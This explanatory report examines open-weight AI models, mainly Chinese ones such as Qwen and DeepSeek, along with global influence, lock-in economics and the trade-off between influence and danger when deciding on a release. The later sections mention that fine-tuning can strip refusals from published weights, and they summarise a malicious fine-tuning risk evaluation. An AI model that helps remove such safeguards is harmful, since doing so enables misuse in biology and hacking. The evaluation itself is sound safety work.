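# Open-Weight AI Models as Instruments of Global Influence and Ecosystem Lock-In

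## Open-weight models and the influence they may bring

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that its developer has put online for anyone to download, run and alter. Many of the best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT, instead run on computers that their developers control. Since early 2025, Chinese companies, especially Alibaba with its Qwen models and the start-up DeepSeek, have become the leading suppliers of open weights to developers in other countries. Their users include firms, universities and governments, many of them in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East). Policy analysts disagree about how much influence this gives China and how far Beijing seeks it. The United States government also treats open models as a way to compete for the world's developers, so the same questions apply to American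 releases.

### What a developer releases

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A very large set of numbers, called weights, determines each prediction. During training, software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, but as Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, points out, they also need separate software to operate it.

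Outsiders can use a company's closed model only through the company's app or its API, a paid connection that lets other software send requests to the company's servers. The company sees the requests, sets the price, can change the model overnight and can cut off a customer. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up those powers over the published version. It can withdraw the file or stop releasing later versions, but it cannot delete copies already on other people's machines.

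Open-weight does not mean open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended that definition to AI in 2024. Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* summarises the requirements: anyone must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. Most open-weight developers withhold training data and much of the code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check everything that shaped it. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on the Chinese developers (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), treats openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can download on varying terms.

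Licence terms affect how businesses can use open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative objected to the limits on commercial use in Meta's Llama licence, and Alibaba and DeepSeek also restricted some of their 2024 models. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, both standard permissive licences that allow almost anyone to use, change and redistribute the model files. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, asked only that businesses using its Kimi K2 credit it if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

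### From a repository to a hospital or bank

Developers who want a model for a particular language or job usually start from the weights of an existing base model instead of training one from scratch. The new model is called a derivative. The most common way to make one is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers also merge the weights of several models, or compress a model by storing each weight less precisely.

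The Thai company iApp Technology, working with the country's association of AI entrepreneurs, built a Thai model from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Alibaba had posted that model, which has 27 billion weights, under the Apache licence on Hugging Face, the American website where most open models are hosted. According to *OpenThai2.0* (2026), iApp Technology's public description of the Thai model, the team assembled about 143,000 training examples. Nearly 93,000 of them taught the model to read Thai handwriting, books, gazettes and government documents. Later batches covered Thai law and administration, then following exact instructions. The team trained the model on three Nvidia H100 processors lent by a Thai company.

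The team kept the cost low by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them instead of retraining the whole model. To adapt a table of weights W, LoRA trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and replaces W with W + BA. A table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. At a rank of 64, the setting iApp chose, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold 512,000. The finished correction takes up 7 gigabytes, compared with about 52 for the complete model.

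The derivative improved mainly at reading, the skill the Thai team had targeted. It got about 26% of characters wrong on difficult handwriting, against 65% for Alibaba's original. Its score on Thai national exams rose only from 0.820 to 0.842, and its score on a broad test of world knowledge slipped from 0.924 to 0.916. The team measured these results itself, on the first release, and had to issue a second version within days to restore Thai knowledge that the first had lost. The results still show how much of a derivative comes from its base, since the Thai engineers added reading skills to a model whose general ability came almost entirely from Alibaba.

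A hospital or bank can then run the result on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A compressed version of 17 gigabytes fits on a good consumer graphics card. Patient files or account records stay on that machine, and iApp says "no data leaves your organization". Alibaba receives no fee and sees no requests. The user also has to do the work a supplier would otherwise do, including testing. iApp has not evaluated the model for medical or legal advice, and recommends using it with authoritative documents and human review for such work.

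OpenThai demonstrates the route more than it proves wide use. Hugging Face counted only 389 downloads of the full-size version in a month. Comparable Thai models have reached institutions of the kind described. The Story Thailand, a business news site, lists Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok among the users of Typhoon, a Thai model from the banking group SCBX. The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* reports that the national ThaiLLM project offers a version from Kasikornbank's technology arm and another, with "qwen3-8b" in its name, from a state laboratory.

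American open-weight models also spread through local developers. Crane AI Labs in Uganda fine-tuned Google's Gemma for Swahili, and Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* lists Ugandan banks, government ministries and an infectious-disease institute among Crane's partners. This is Google's own publicity, and it does not show how much any of them use the model.

Size limits how far this independence goes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would occupy 1.4 terabytes and need eighteen 80-gigabyte processors to hold it. A clinic can run a small model on its own computers, but most organisations will have to rent computers to run the largest open models, and who owns those computers then matters a good deal.

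### The companies and governments involved

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release capable models openly, and they profile four of the companies below. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, adds MiniMax.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, the broadest of the open families. The Qwen3 generation ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights and, by Alibaba's own account, covered 119 languages.
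- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, made its name with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It has no cloud business of its own.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi, whose strengths are programming and the operation of other software. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in it.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It came out of Tsinghua University and has state investors. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it.
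- MiniMax, a Shanghai company that former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime founded in 2021, makes text and video models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, led the open-weight field with Llama. It has since grown more guarded, though it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, in August 2026.
- Google keeps its main Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma.
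- OpenAI sells access to closed models. In August 2025 it released two open-weight ones, called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2.

The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology in its AI plans since 2017 and presents open models abroad as help for poorer countries. It controls exports through its Ministry of Commerce, and in autumn 2026 it proposed new rules that could reach AI models. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and its 2025 AI Action Plan made open models part of national strategy. In both countries, companies train the models discussed here and decide what to publish, within limits the state can tighten. Claims that a government wants influence therefore need separate evidence from claims about why a company released a model.

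Meta took an early lead with its first LLaMA model, released in February 2023, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on it. Business & Finance recounts that developers in Southeast Asia did the same, and also used models from Google and the French firm Mistral, until Qwen widened their choice in 2024. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value that any American company had ever recorded. Developers adopted R1 because it was free to modify, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. Baidu, whose chief executive had been a prominent defender of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 that June. Meta meanwhile withheld the largest version of Llama 4. By September 2025, Qwen had passed Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face.

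China's lead is only among open models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's composite index late in 2026, while Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

### Technical, political and informational influence

Technical influence is control over the tools that other people build with. Developers who begin from one family of models learn its quirks and write software around its formats. Luong argues that if Chinese models become the default starting point, China will shape the architecture, data formats and security characteristics of AI systems well beyond its borders. Adoption may also lead to sales. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that the decision of Singapore's national AI programme to build on Qwen could bring customers from across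 Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud, and they note that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* holds that open release also widens the market for China's own AI processors and spreads Chinese technical standards to the Global South. The Jamestown Foundation is a Washington research group, and Luong's paper serves a body charged with finding risks in trade with China. Both papers make a stronger case that these effects could happen than that they have happened.

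Political influence consists of goodwill and leverage. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, presents the Kimi K3 release as a bridge across a global "intelligence gap" and contrasts it with an oligopoly of closed Western companies. At a Shanghai conference that same month, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered there. Leverage would come from the ability to withhold models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposed export controls as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models abroad if it chose. Such a threat would mostly affect access to future models, since the Thai hospital's copy would keep working.

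Informational influence comes through the content of a model's answers. Chinese developers must satisfy domestic rules on political speech, and Luong warns that their models may censor some subjects as a result. A Thai team that fine-tunes Qwen to read handwriting has no particular reason to look for this censorship, let alone remove it. American models also reflect the assumptions of their training text and of the companies that tuned them. Southeast Asian teams make their own versions partly because they want local languages and sensitivities properly represented.

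The three kinds of influence can occur separately. A bank that runs a Qwen derivative on its own machines buys nothing from Alibaba's cloud, and Beijing cannot shut the model off, but it may still inherit any slant in the base model. A ministry that rents DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud depends on a Chinese supplier even if it never uses the model for anything political. Download counts do not distinguish between these two cases.

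### Three open questions

Adopting a model may lead to lock-in, where the burden of switching suppliers outweighs the benefit of a better alternative. Fine-tuning work, staff training and cloud contracts all make switching harder, but developers have changed base models before. Google DeepMind reports that SCBX's Typhoon team built one flagship on Llama 3.1 and, after comparing several open models, built its successor on Google's Gemma 3. In South Korea, the share of new models with an American base fell from 79.5% in 2023 to 35.9% in the first eight months of 2026, according to a Korean study cited in Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*. The Chinese gain is evidence that the earlier American lead did not lock developers in.

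It is unclear whether influence is a reason for releasing weights or only a result. Companies have their own motives, since open release earns researchers credibility and can build a large user base to steer towards paid services. DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little direct state help, and senior officials embraced it only after its V3 model had drawn attention. A government may welcome influence that it did not plan. Evidence that influence is a motive would include releases that make poor commercial sense without it, or officials pressing companies to publish weights to encourage foreign adoption.

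As models grow more capable, the pursuit of influence through open weights may conflict with safety. Some abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons, could cause mass harm. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests and ban users, but once weights are public, others can train the refusals away and the developer cannot recall the model. A state that values foreign adoption might accept more of that danger, or it might put its own security first. Jamestown reports that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the risks of open weights, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has reportedly ruled out open-sourcing models capable of superintelligence. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no imminent change in Chinese policy, but thought that a serious AI accident or a threat to national security could lead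 the government to restrict open releases quickly.

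## Whether a free model can lock its users in

A company that gives a product away may expect to earn the money back from customers who later find it hard to leave. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1980s. Open-weight models do not fit this pattern well, because Alibaba, for example, cannot raise the price of a model file that a Thai bank already has. Any lock-in has to come from what users build around the model or from what they still need after downloading it.

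### The economic theory

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) models products, such as telephones, that become more useful as more people use them. A buyer will pay r + v(n), where r is the product's value on its own and v(n) is the value added by a network expected to have n users. Open models benefit less directly, through the guides, adapters and bug fixes that other users publish. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with rivals', while firms with small networks tend to favour it. The Chinese laboratories, as latecomers, therefore had reason to make their models work with the tools developers already used. Alibaba's interest in compatibility may weaken now that Qwen leads.

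Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how early accidents can decide which of two technologies, A or B, takes over a market. Adopters arrive in random order, some preferring A and others B, and each adopter of a technology raises its value to later adopters by an amount s. Someone who likes B better by an amount d will still choose A once A leads by more than d/s adopters. From then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing, even if B would have served people better in the long run. Arthur's adopters choose only once, whereas a software firm can choose again whenever a new AI model appears.

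Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard explains why choices may still persist. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists had trained on them, and new typists then learned QWERTY because offices used it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, lists David's three conditions: the parts of a system must fit together, a technique must bring greater returns as more people adopt it, and the investment must be hard to reverse. Railways meet all three, and new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they joined, even where engineers preferred another. The third condition is the doubtful one for open models, because users can delete one model and download another at almost no cost.

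Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* explains how both network effects and switching costs bind customers to a seller when products are incompatible, which the seller can then exploit. Firms foresee this and compete for customers early, with introductory offers and price wars. A free model looks like a very generous introductory offer, but the comparison holds only if the giver later sells something that users cannot easily get elsewhere.

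The main objection comes from *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995), which separates three situations that economists had treated as one. In the first, past events determine which of several equally good options people adopt, and nobody loses. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, then regret the choice but find that switching costs too much. In the third, people end up with a worse product even though they knew enough to do better. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third is a market failure, and that it rests on implausible assumptions because somebody could profit by arranging a switch if users would gain more from it than it cost. They had already disputed the claim that typists are locked into an inferior QWERTY keyboard, pointing out that the inventor of the rival Dvorak keyboard was involved in the best-known trial in Dvorak's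 favour.

Their objection is about efficiency, which is a different concern from a government's worry about dependence. A ministry may have chosen Qwen sensibly in 2025 and still be exposed to a Chinese supplier in 2028.

### A firm that considers moving

In this example with invented figures, a firm running an open model could save $800 a month by moving to a rival, but rewriting, retraining and testing would cost $15,000. The firm stays if it counts 12 months of savings ($9,600) but switches if it counts 24 months ($19,200).

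Now suppose that other users of the old model share tools, such as fixes and test sets in the local language, that are worth $500 a month to the firm. Leaving would mean losing them, which cuts the saving from switching to $300 a month. The firm would save only $7,200 over 24 months and would need 50 months to recover the $15,000 cost of switching, so it stays. If every user moved together, the tools would move too and each firm would come out $4,200 ahead after two years, but no firm gains by moving alone. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect someone to break this deadlock, and the rival's developer has an obvious reason to pay for porting the tools.

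Switching to another model adds less cost when a firm is due to upgrade, because moving to the next version of its current model also requires retraining its adapters and retesting its prompts. If the firm would spend $9,000 of the $15,000 switching cost on the upgrade anyway, leaving at that point costs only $6,000 extra, which a saving of $800 a month recovers in under eight months. Frequent releases therefore give users more chances to leave at a lower cost.

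A user can also be locked in without anyone profiting from it. If only one company hosts the old model, that host could raise the firm's bill by up to $325 a month before switching would pay for itself within two years, but if the firm runs its own copy, no host can charge it.

### Who could charge, cut off or steer

Once users have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot charge for that copy or cut off access to it. The developer can still influence users through any slant in the model, and it can set the terms of the next version.

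*Fine-tuning data and adapters.* An adapter, the small correction to a model's weights that LoRA produces, works only with the weights it was trained on. The Thai team's adapter would be useless on Google's Gemma or the next Qwen, but the team could use the same training examples to fine-tune either one. Since the team owns the examples, no supplier can charge for them, and switching would mainly require another training run. A customer who fine-tunes inside a supplier's cloud is worse off if the supplier does not let them export the adapter.

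Each model family has its own prompt format, with markers that separate a user's question from the model's answer, and its own tool-calling format for requests such as a database search. The developer picks these formats and so shapes how others write software, but earns nothing from them. Instructions written for one model may work badly with another. A hospital that switches models could easily spend more on checking that the new one is safe than on rewriting its instructions.

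Open-source serving programs such as vLLM run models from most families through the same kind of interface, so switching an application to another model may require little more than changing the model name. The programs' maintainers have some influence over which models are adopted, since they decide which new designs to support first. Luong describes Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore as Chinese alternatives to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the American toolkits for building AI systems. A developer who had written only for MindSpore would have more code to rewrite when switching.

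A cloud company bills for use, can close an account and decides which models its customers see first. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, report that Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. They attribute much of the growth to developers who build on Alibaba's free Qwen models. The 34% covers the whole cloud business, so it does not measure how many foreign developers pay Alibaba or how hard they would find it to leave. Amazon or a local company can host the same Qwen weights, so a customer can change hosts and keep the model, though moving stored data, security settings and staff routines takes work.

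Programs use Nvidia's processors through its CUDA software, which works only on Nvidia hardware. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend processors is CANN. A model's weights can run on either company's chips, but engineers must rewrite the fast routines that do the arithmetic. Kotasthane and colleagues put Ascend at roughly 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running models. Hardware comes closest to David's condition of an investment that is hard to reverse. The seller is paid at purchase and can later withhold updates, and governments can stop further sales, as Washington has done to China. Huawei could also steer buyers by tuning Ascend for a few chosen models. Chinese models do not require Chinese chips, however, and the Thai team trained its Qwen derivative on H100s.

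A formal technical standard steers people when a regulator or a large buyer requires it. Holders of patents on the required methods may also be able to charge for their use. Luong reports that China's internet regulator published a framework for AI standards in September 2025 that emphasizes the risks of open-source models, and expects China's domestic standards to matter more abroad as Chinese models spread. But a developer in Nairobi doesn't adopt a Chinese standard just by downloading Qwen, unless the model's own formats count as one.

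### Nvidia and the main repository

Repositories are the remaining layer. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to acquire the most important of them, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

A repository can't easily cut users off from a model, because anyone with a copy and a permissive licence can post it elsewhere. Alibaba has run a rival repository, ModelScope, since 2022. A repository can more easily steer users, because most people choose from what a site shows them. Huang promises that Hugging Face will carry models from every developer, support competing chips and clouds, and never require Nvidia hardware, but he makes no promise about the order of search results or which chip customers are offered by default. The Indian Express'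 *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports a related worry, that Nvidia could arrange for hosted models to run fastest on its own processors. Huang also says Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, so it would both own the site and supply some of its content.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before and called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official*. The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. In early December the purchase still needed regulators' approval,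 and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that Delangue still expected it to close on schedule.

The purchase could weaken Chinese influence. Developers outside China find Qwen and DeepSeek mainly through an American website that an American chipmaker may soon own, and Washington could press that owner to remove Chinese models. Developers would then have to look on Alibaba's ModelScope, which would be less convenient but might bring Alibaba closer to its users.

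### Luong's two loops

Lock-in theory mostly concerns the user, but Luong argues that adoption also strengthens the supplier, through two loops that reinforce each other. In the digital loop, developers adapt cheap open models and publish the results. Laboratories build on each other's work, and the better models attract more developers. In the physical loop, factories, logistics firms and robot makers use the models, which generates data that nobody could collect from the web, and that data improves the models. Small models connect the two loops, because a factory can adapt one cheaply and run it without the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that American chip controls, which target the training of large models, do not affect the physical loop.

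The first step of the digital loop, in which one company's weights help another company, is well supported. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made a widely used video-captioning model by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's, and DeepSeek built a reasoning model on Qwen. But the loop also needs outside adaptations to make the next Qwen better, and these cases do not show that. Kotasthane and colleagues recount that Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, has said that publishing weights does not help to improve the base model, although it can bring in customers. The benefits also cross borders. DeepSeek made versions of its reasoning model from Meta's Llama as well, and American laboratories can study and use the Chinese weights.

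Better models seem to win users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), an analysis of about 1,500 open language models, finds that the best Chinese models passed the best American open ones on public rankings late in 2024. Chinese models took the lead in total adoption the following summer. Any country whose developers moved ahead would gain users in the same way.

The evidence for the physical loop is thinner. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI, fed by high-definition cameras, improved quality inspection, cut repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The factory's data improved its own inspection, but Luong records serious obstacles to such data reaching the companies that train base models. China's data security law limits sharing, and a co-founder of Z.ai has called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier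 have published training data, so some data can reach model developers, but foreign laboratories can use it too.

Chinese developers often receive no usage data from outside China, because users can run the models themselves. A bank that runs its own copy of Qwen, for example, sends Alibaba nothing. Developers learn most from the requests that pass through their own servers, and American developers lead in such requests. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models drew 93% of visits to language-model websites in August 2025.

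Suppose both loops worked as well as Luong expects. Chinese models would become better and cheaper, and more foreigners would choose them. Those users would have a good reason to stay, but they could still leave if the models fell behind.

### How readily users switch

One argument against lock-in is that nobody can take back a downloaded copy. A user who wants to switch models can usually run the new one on the same serving software. Many developers also use several models at once. Nvidia researchers, whose work Luong cites, recommend giving routine steps to small models and using a large one only for difficult reasoning. A firm that builds its software this way can replace one model without changing the others. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter crediting open weights with reducing the risk of lock-in to a single provider, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's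 $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. Several of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

Evidence from 2023 to 2026 mostly supports the view that a free model does not lock its users in. Lambert and Brand measured each model family's monthly share of new derivatives. Within about two years, Mistral and Meta had both lost the lead. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%.

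Changes were even faster on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one connection. Lambert and Brand compared how much text each company's open models processed there. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share was up to 75.6% in June but 31.1% the following January, when a Xiaomi model released only the month before had 27.2%.

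OpenRouter's data exaggerate how easy it is to switch, because its customers have picked a service that makes switching simple. The data also cover only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that Meta had dropped out of the top ten. The derivative figures count only new projects, so they don't show whether a company that built on Llama in 2024 still uses it. Some loyalty is still visible, as Llama and Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few recent releases.

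These numbers do not measure how often individual firms change models, but some developers do switch. The Typhoon team moved from Llama to Gemma, and Singapore's national programme decided to change its base to Qwen. The numbers do show that a leading family can lose new projects quickly when a better one appears. Qwen has not yet faced that test. Its share of new derivatives has stayed at 40% or more since May 2025, which could mean that lock-in has begun, or only that Alibaba kept releasing good models. OpenAI's success offers some support for the second explanation. The company was almost a newcomer to open weights, yet six months after release its larger gpt-oss model had about twenty times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as the benchmark for its size and age.

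### Dependence on the next version, the cloud and skills

People who worry about dependence can accept all of this and reply that nobody wants to run a 2026 model in 2029. A user's old copy falls behind as rivals' products improve, and the developer decides who gets the new one. Kotasthane and colleagues say the effect depends on the "compensation delay," the time other countries' laboratories would need to fill the gap if China stopped publishing its best models. A delay of a few months would give Beijing little leverage, but 12 to 18 months would give it real bargaining power, especially over developing countries that had built on Chinese models.

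If the withheld version would be worth $800 a month to the invented firm and rivals catch up in six months, the firm would lose $4,800, and it could keep using its old copy while it waits. If rivals need 18 months, it would lose $14,400, nearly as much as the cost of moving. The delay would probably be short for small models, since Google, OpenAI and Nvidia all publish good ones, and longer for the largest, where Chinese companies face less competition from other open models.

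The cloud can lock users in more tightly, because a provider can change the terms for customers it already has. Kotasthane and colleagues expect that Alibaba could one day move its customers from free downloads to paid access. They judge that this lock-in has barely begun and needs another 12 to 18 months of growth in the cloud business. If China closed its models before then, developers would go elsewhere and Alibaba would lose the customers it had hoped to win by giving the models away.

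Skills are harder to measure. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries. An engineer who learns fine-tuning on Qwen can use the same methods on Gemma, but knowledge of one company's cloud controls or of the tools for Ascend chips transfers less easily. A ministry that rents DeepSeek on Huawei's cloud, with Huawei-trained staff, would have to replace the host and retrain the staff to switch providers, even though the model is free to download. A hospital with its own copy of a Qwen derivative would need a new training run and careful tests to switch models.

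## When influence would outweigh danger: the release decision in theory

Foreign adoption of an open model can bring sales, prestige and influence over technical formats, even when users could easily switch to another model. The desire for these gains becomes a safety problem if it leads someone to release a model they would otherwise have withheld. A short calculation shows when that would happen.

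### The basic calculation

Suppose a state or company has trained a model and must either publish the weights or sell access through an API. B is what it gains by publishing instead of selling, so B includes influence and new cloud customers, minus the lost sales. Publishing also adds some probability p of a disaster that would cost the world L, and a share s of that loss would fall on the releaser. A releaser that considers only its own interests publishes when

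B > s × p × L

Suppose, in arbitrary units chosen for illustration, that a releaser gains B = 10 from publishing a model's weights, a disaster would cause the world a loss of L = 1,000, and the releaser would bear a share s = 0.3 of that loss. If publishing adds a 2% chance of disaster, the releaser's own expected loss is 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 6, so it publishes, although the world's expected loss is 20. If the added chance is 5%, the releaser's own expected loss is 15, so it withholds the weights. The threshold is 10 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000), or about 3.3%.

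The same releaser would stop at 1% if it bore the whole loss. Some releases between 1% and 3.3% can still be worthwhile, because other people benefit from free models too. If clinics, students and firms elsewhere gained 15, the total gain would be 25 and the release would be worth its danger up to 2.5%. But some of B may come at another state's expense, which would lower that figure.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes a laboratory in nearly the same terms, as maximising profit minus the share of expected harm it has to bear. Commey points out that a company hoping to make its model a standard may publish too freely, because others bear the harm from misuse, while one that relies on subscriptions may withhold a model that the world would be better off having.

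The tipping point depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If L were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the tipping point would fall to 0.033%, so even a selfish government that believes the estimate should be very cautious about a model that could help start a pandemic. Influence can more easily outweigh danger when the damage is limited or falls mostly on foreigners, as with fraud and break-ins abroad. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a related result for two firms racing under a shared risk of disaster. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, the race can go on indefinitely if the risk is low but is ruled out if the risk is high.

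### Marginal risk and the ratchet

The p in the formula is only the danger a release adds. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, one more model adds little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) built a framework around this marginal risk, comparing open models with closed ones and with older tools such as web search. It found the evidence of added danger weak for several kinds of misuse, but presented this assessment as likely to change as models and defences improved.

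Marginal risk also depends on who the attackers are and how long they would otherwise wait. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers will find a substitute for a restricted model at a steady rate, by theft, copying or a foreign release. At the paper's illustrative rate, 61% of them would have one within a year. Publishing the model would therefore give this group, on average, only 39% of its usefulness beyond what they would have had by then anyway. Casual attackers have no such routes, so they would gain nearly all of it.

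The laboratory that withheld its model at p = 5% may have reason to publish once a rival releases the weights of a comparable model, because most of the danger then exists whatever the laboratory does. If its own release would add only a 1% risk, its expected loss falls from 15 to 3 and publishing is again the better choice, although its model is no safer than before. A rival's closed model would lower p by less, since its developer keeps control of it.

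Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety rules. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found provisions that let a company reduce its precautions once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Under OpenAI's version, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company must confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, remain more protective than that rival, and share information to support the claim. These conditions slow the decline in precautions, but a company that promises only to be stricter than its laxest rival can still lower its standards as that rival does.

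OpenAI also compared its open-weight gpt-oss with other models before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 and not substantially stronger than other open models, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that such a comparison is "a moving target". It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

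Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose five successive releases each add a 3% chance of disaster. The releaser's expected loss from each is 9, just under the gain of 10, so all five go ahead, and together they create a 14% chance of at least one disaster. A single release that added 14% would have meant an expected loss of 42, and nobody would have made it. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can make each increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that ten companies adding 1% each in a month add 10% in total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a similar warning but notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve.

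Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release does, because withholding a model that adds no danger protects nobody and deprives its users. The problem is resetting the baseline after every release, which a fixed ceiling on total risk would avoid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and does not raise that limit for the next plant when one has a poor record.

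### Leading the open field

In models of AI races, the most capable developer usually has the advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which each competitor's score is its capability minus its chosen level of safety, defined as the chance of avoiding disaster. If its rival chooses zero safety, a developer that leads by 0.1 in capability can choose a safety level of at most 0.1 without falling behind. A larger lead allows more safety.

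Competition for users of open weights is different because those users can choose only among published models. Suppose a laboratory has published a model that scores 55 on some test, the best open rival scores 50, and the laboratory also has an unpublished model that scores 70. The published model already attracts most developers who want weights. Publishing the stronger model would win few more and would give up the chance to sell it. If the added gain were 2 instead of 10, the tipping point would drop from 3.3% to about 0.7%. The laboratory loses little by waiting until a rival comes close. Even if a rival then published a model that scored 60, the laboratory could regain the lead by publishing a smaller model that scored 62.

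Some evidence suggests that companies behave this way for commercial reasons. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared 86 older language models with the best open model available when each came out. An extra 10 points of lead on a 100-point test was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage-point lower chance that the developer would publish the model. The model's absolute score made almost no difference once Habibi accounted for the lead. In the accompanying theory, a firm publishes when outside developers' improvements are worth more to it than licence fees, and sells access once its lead is large enough. The sample is small and shows only a correlation, and the theory leaves out national influence.

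*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds competition over two periods. A developer that makes its model too open in the first period loses to a newcomer in the second, while one that expects to lose anyway makes its model as open as it can and takes its profit early. A company that trails the closed leaders may therefore have business reasons to be open even without state support.

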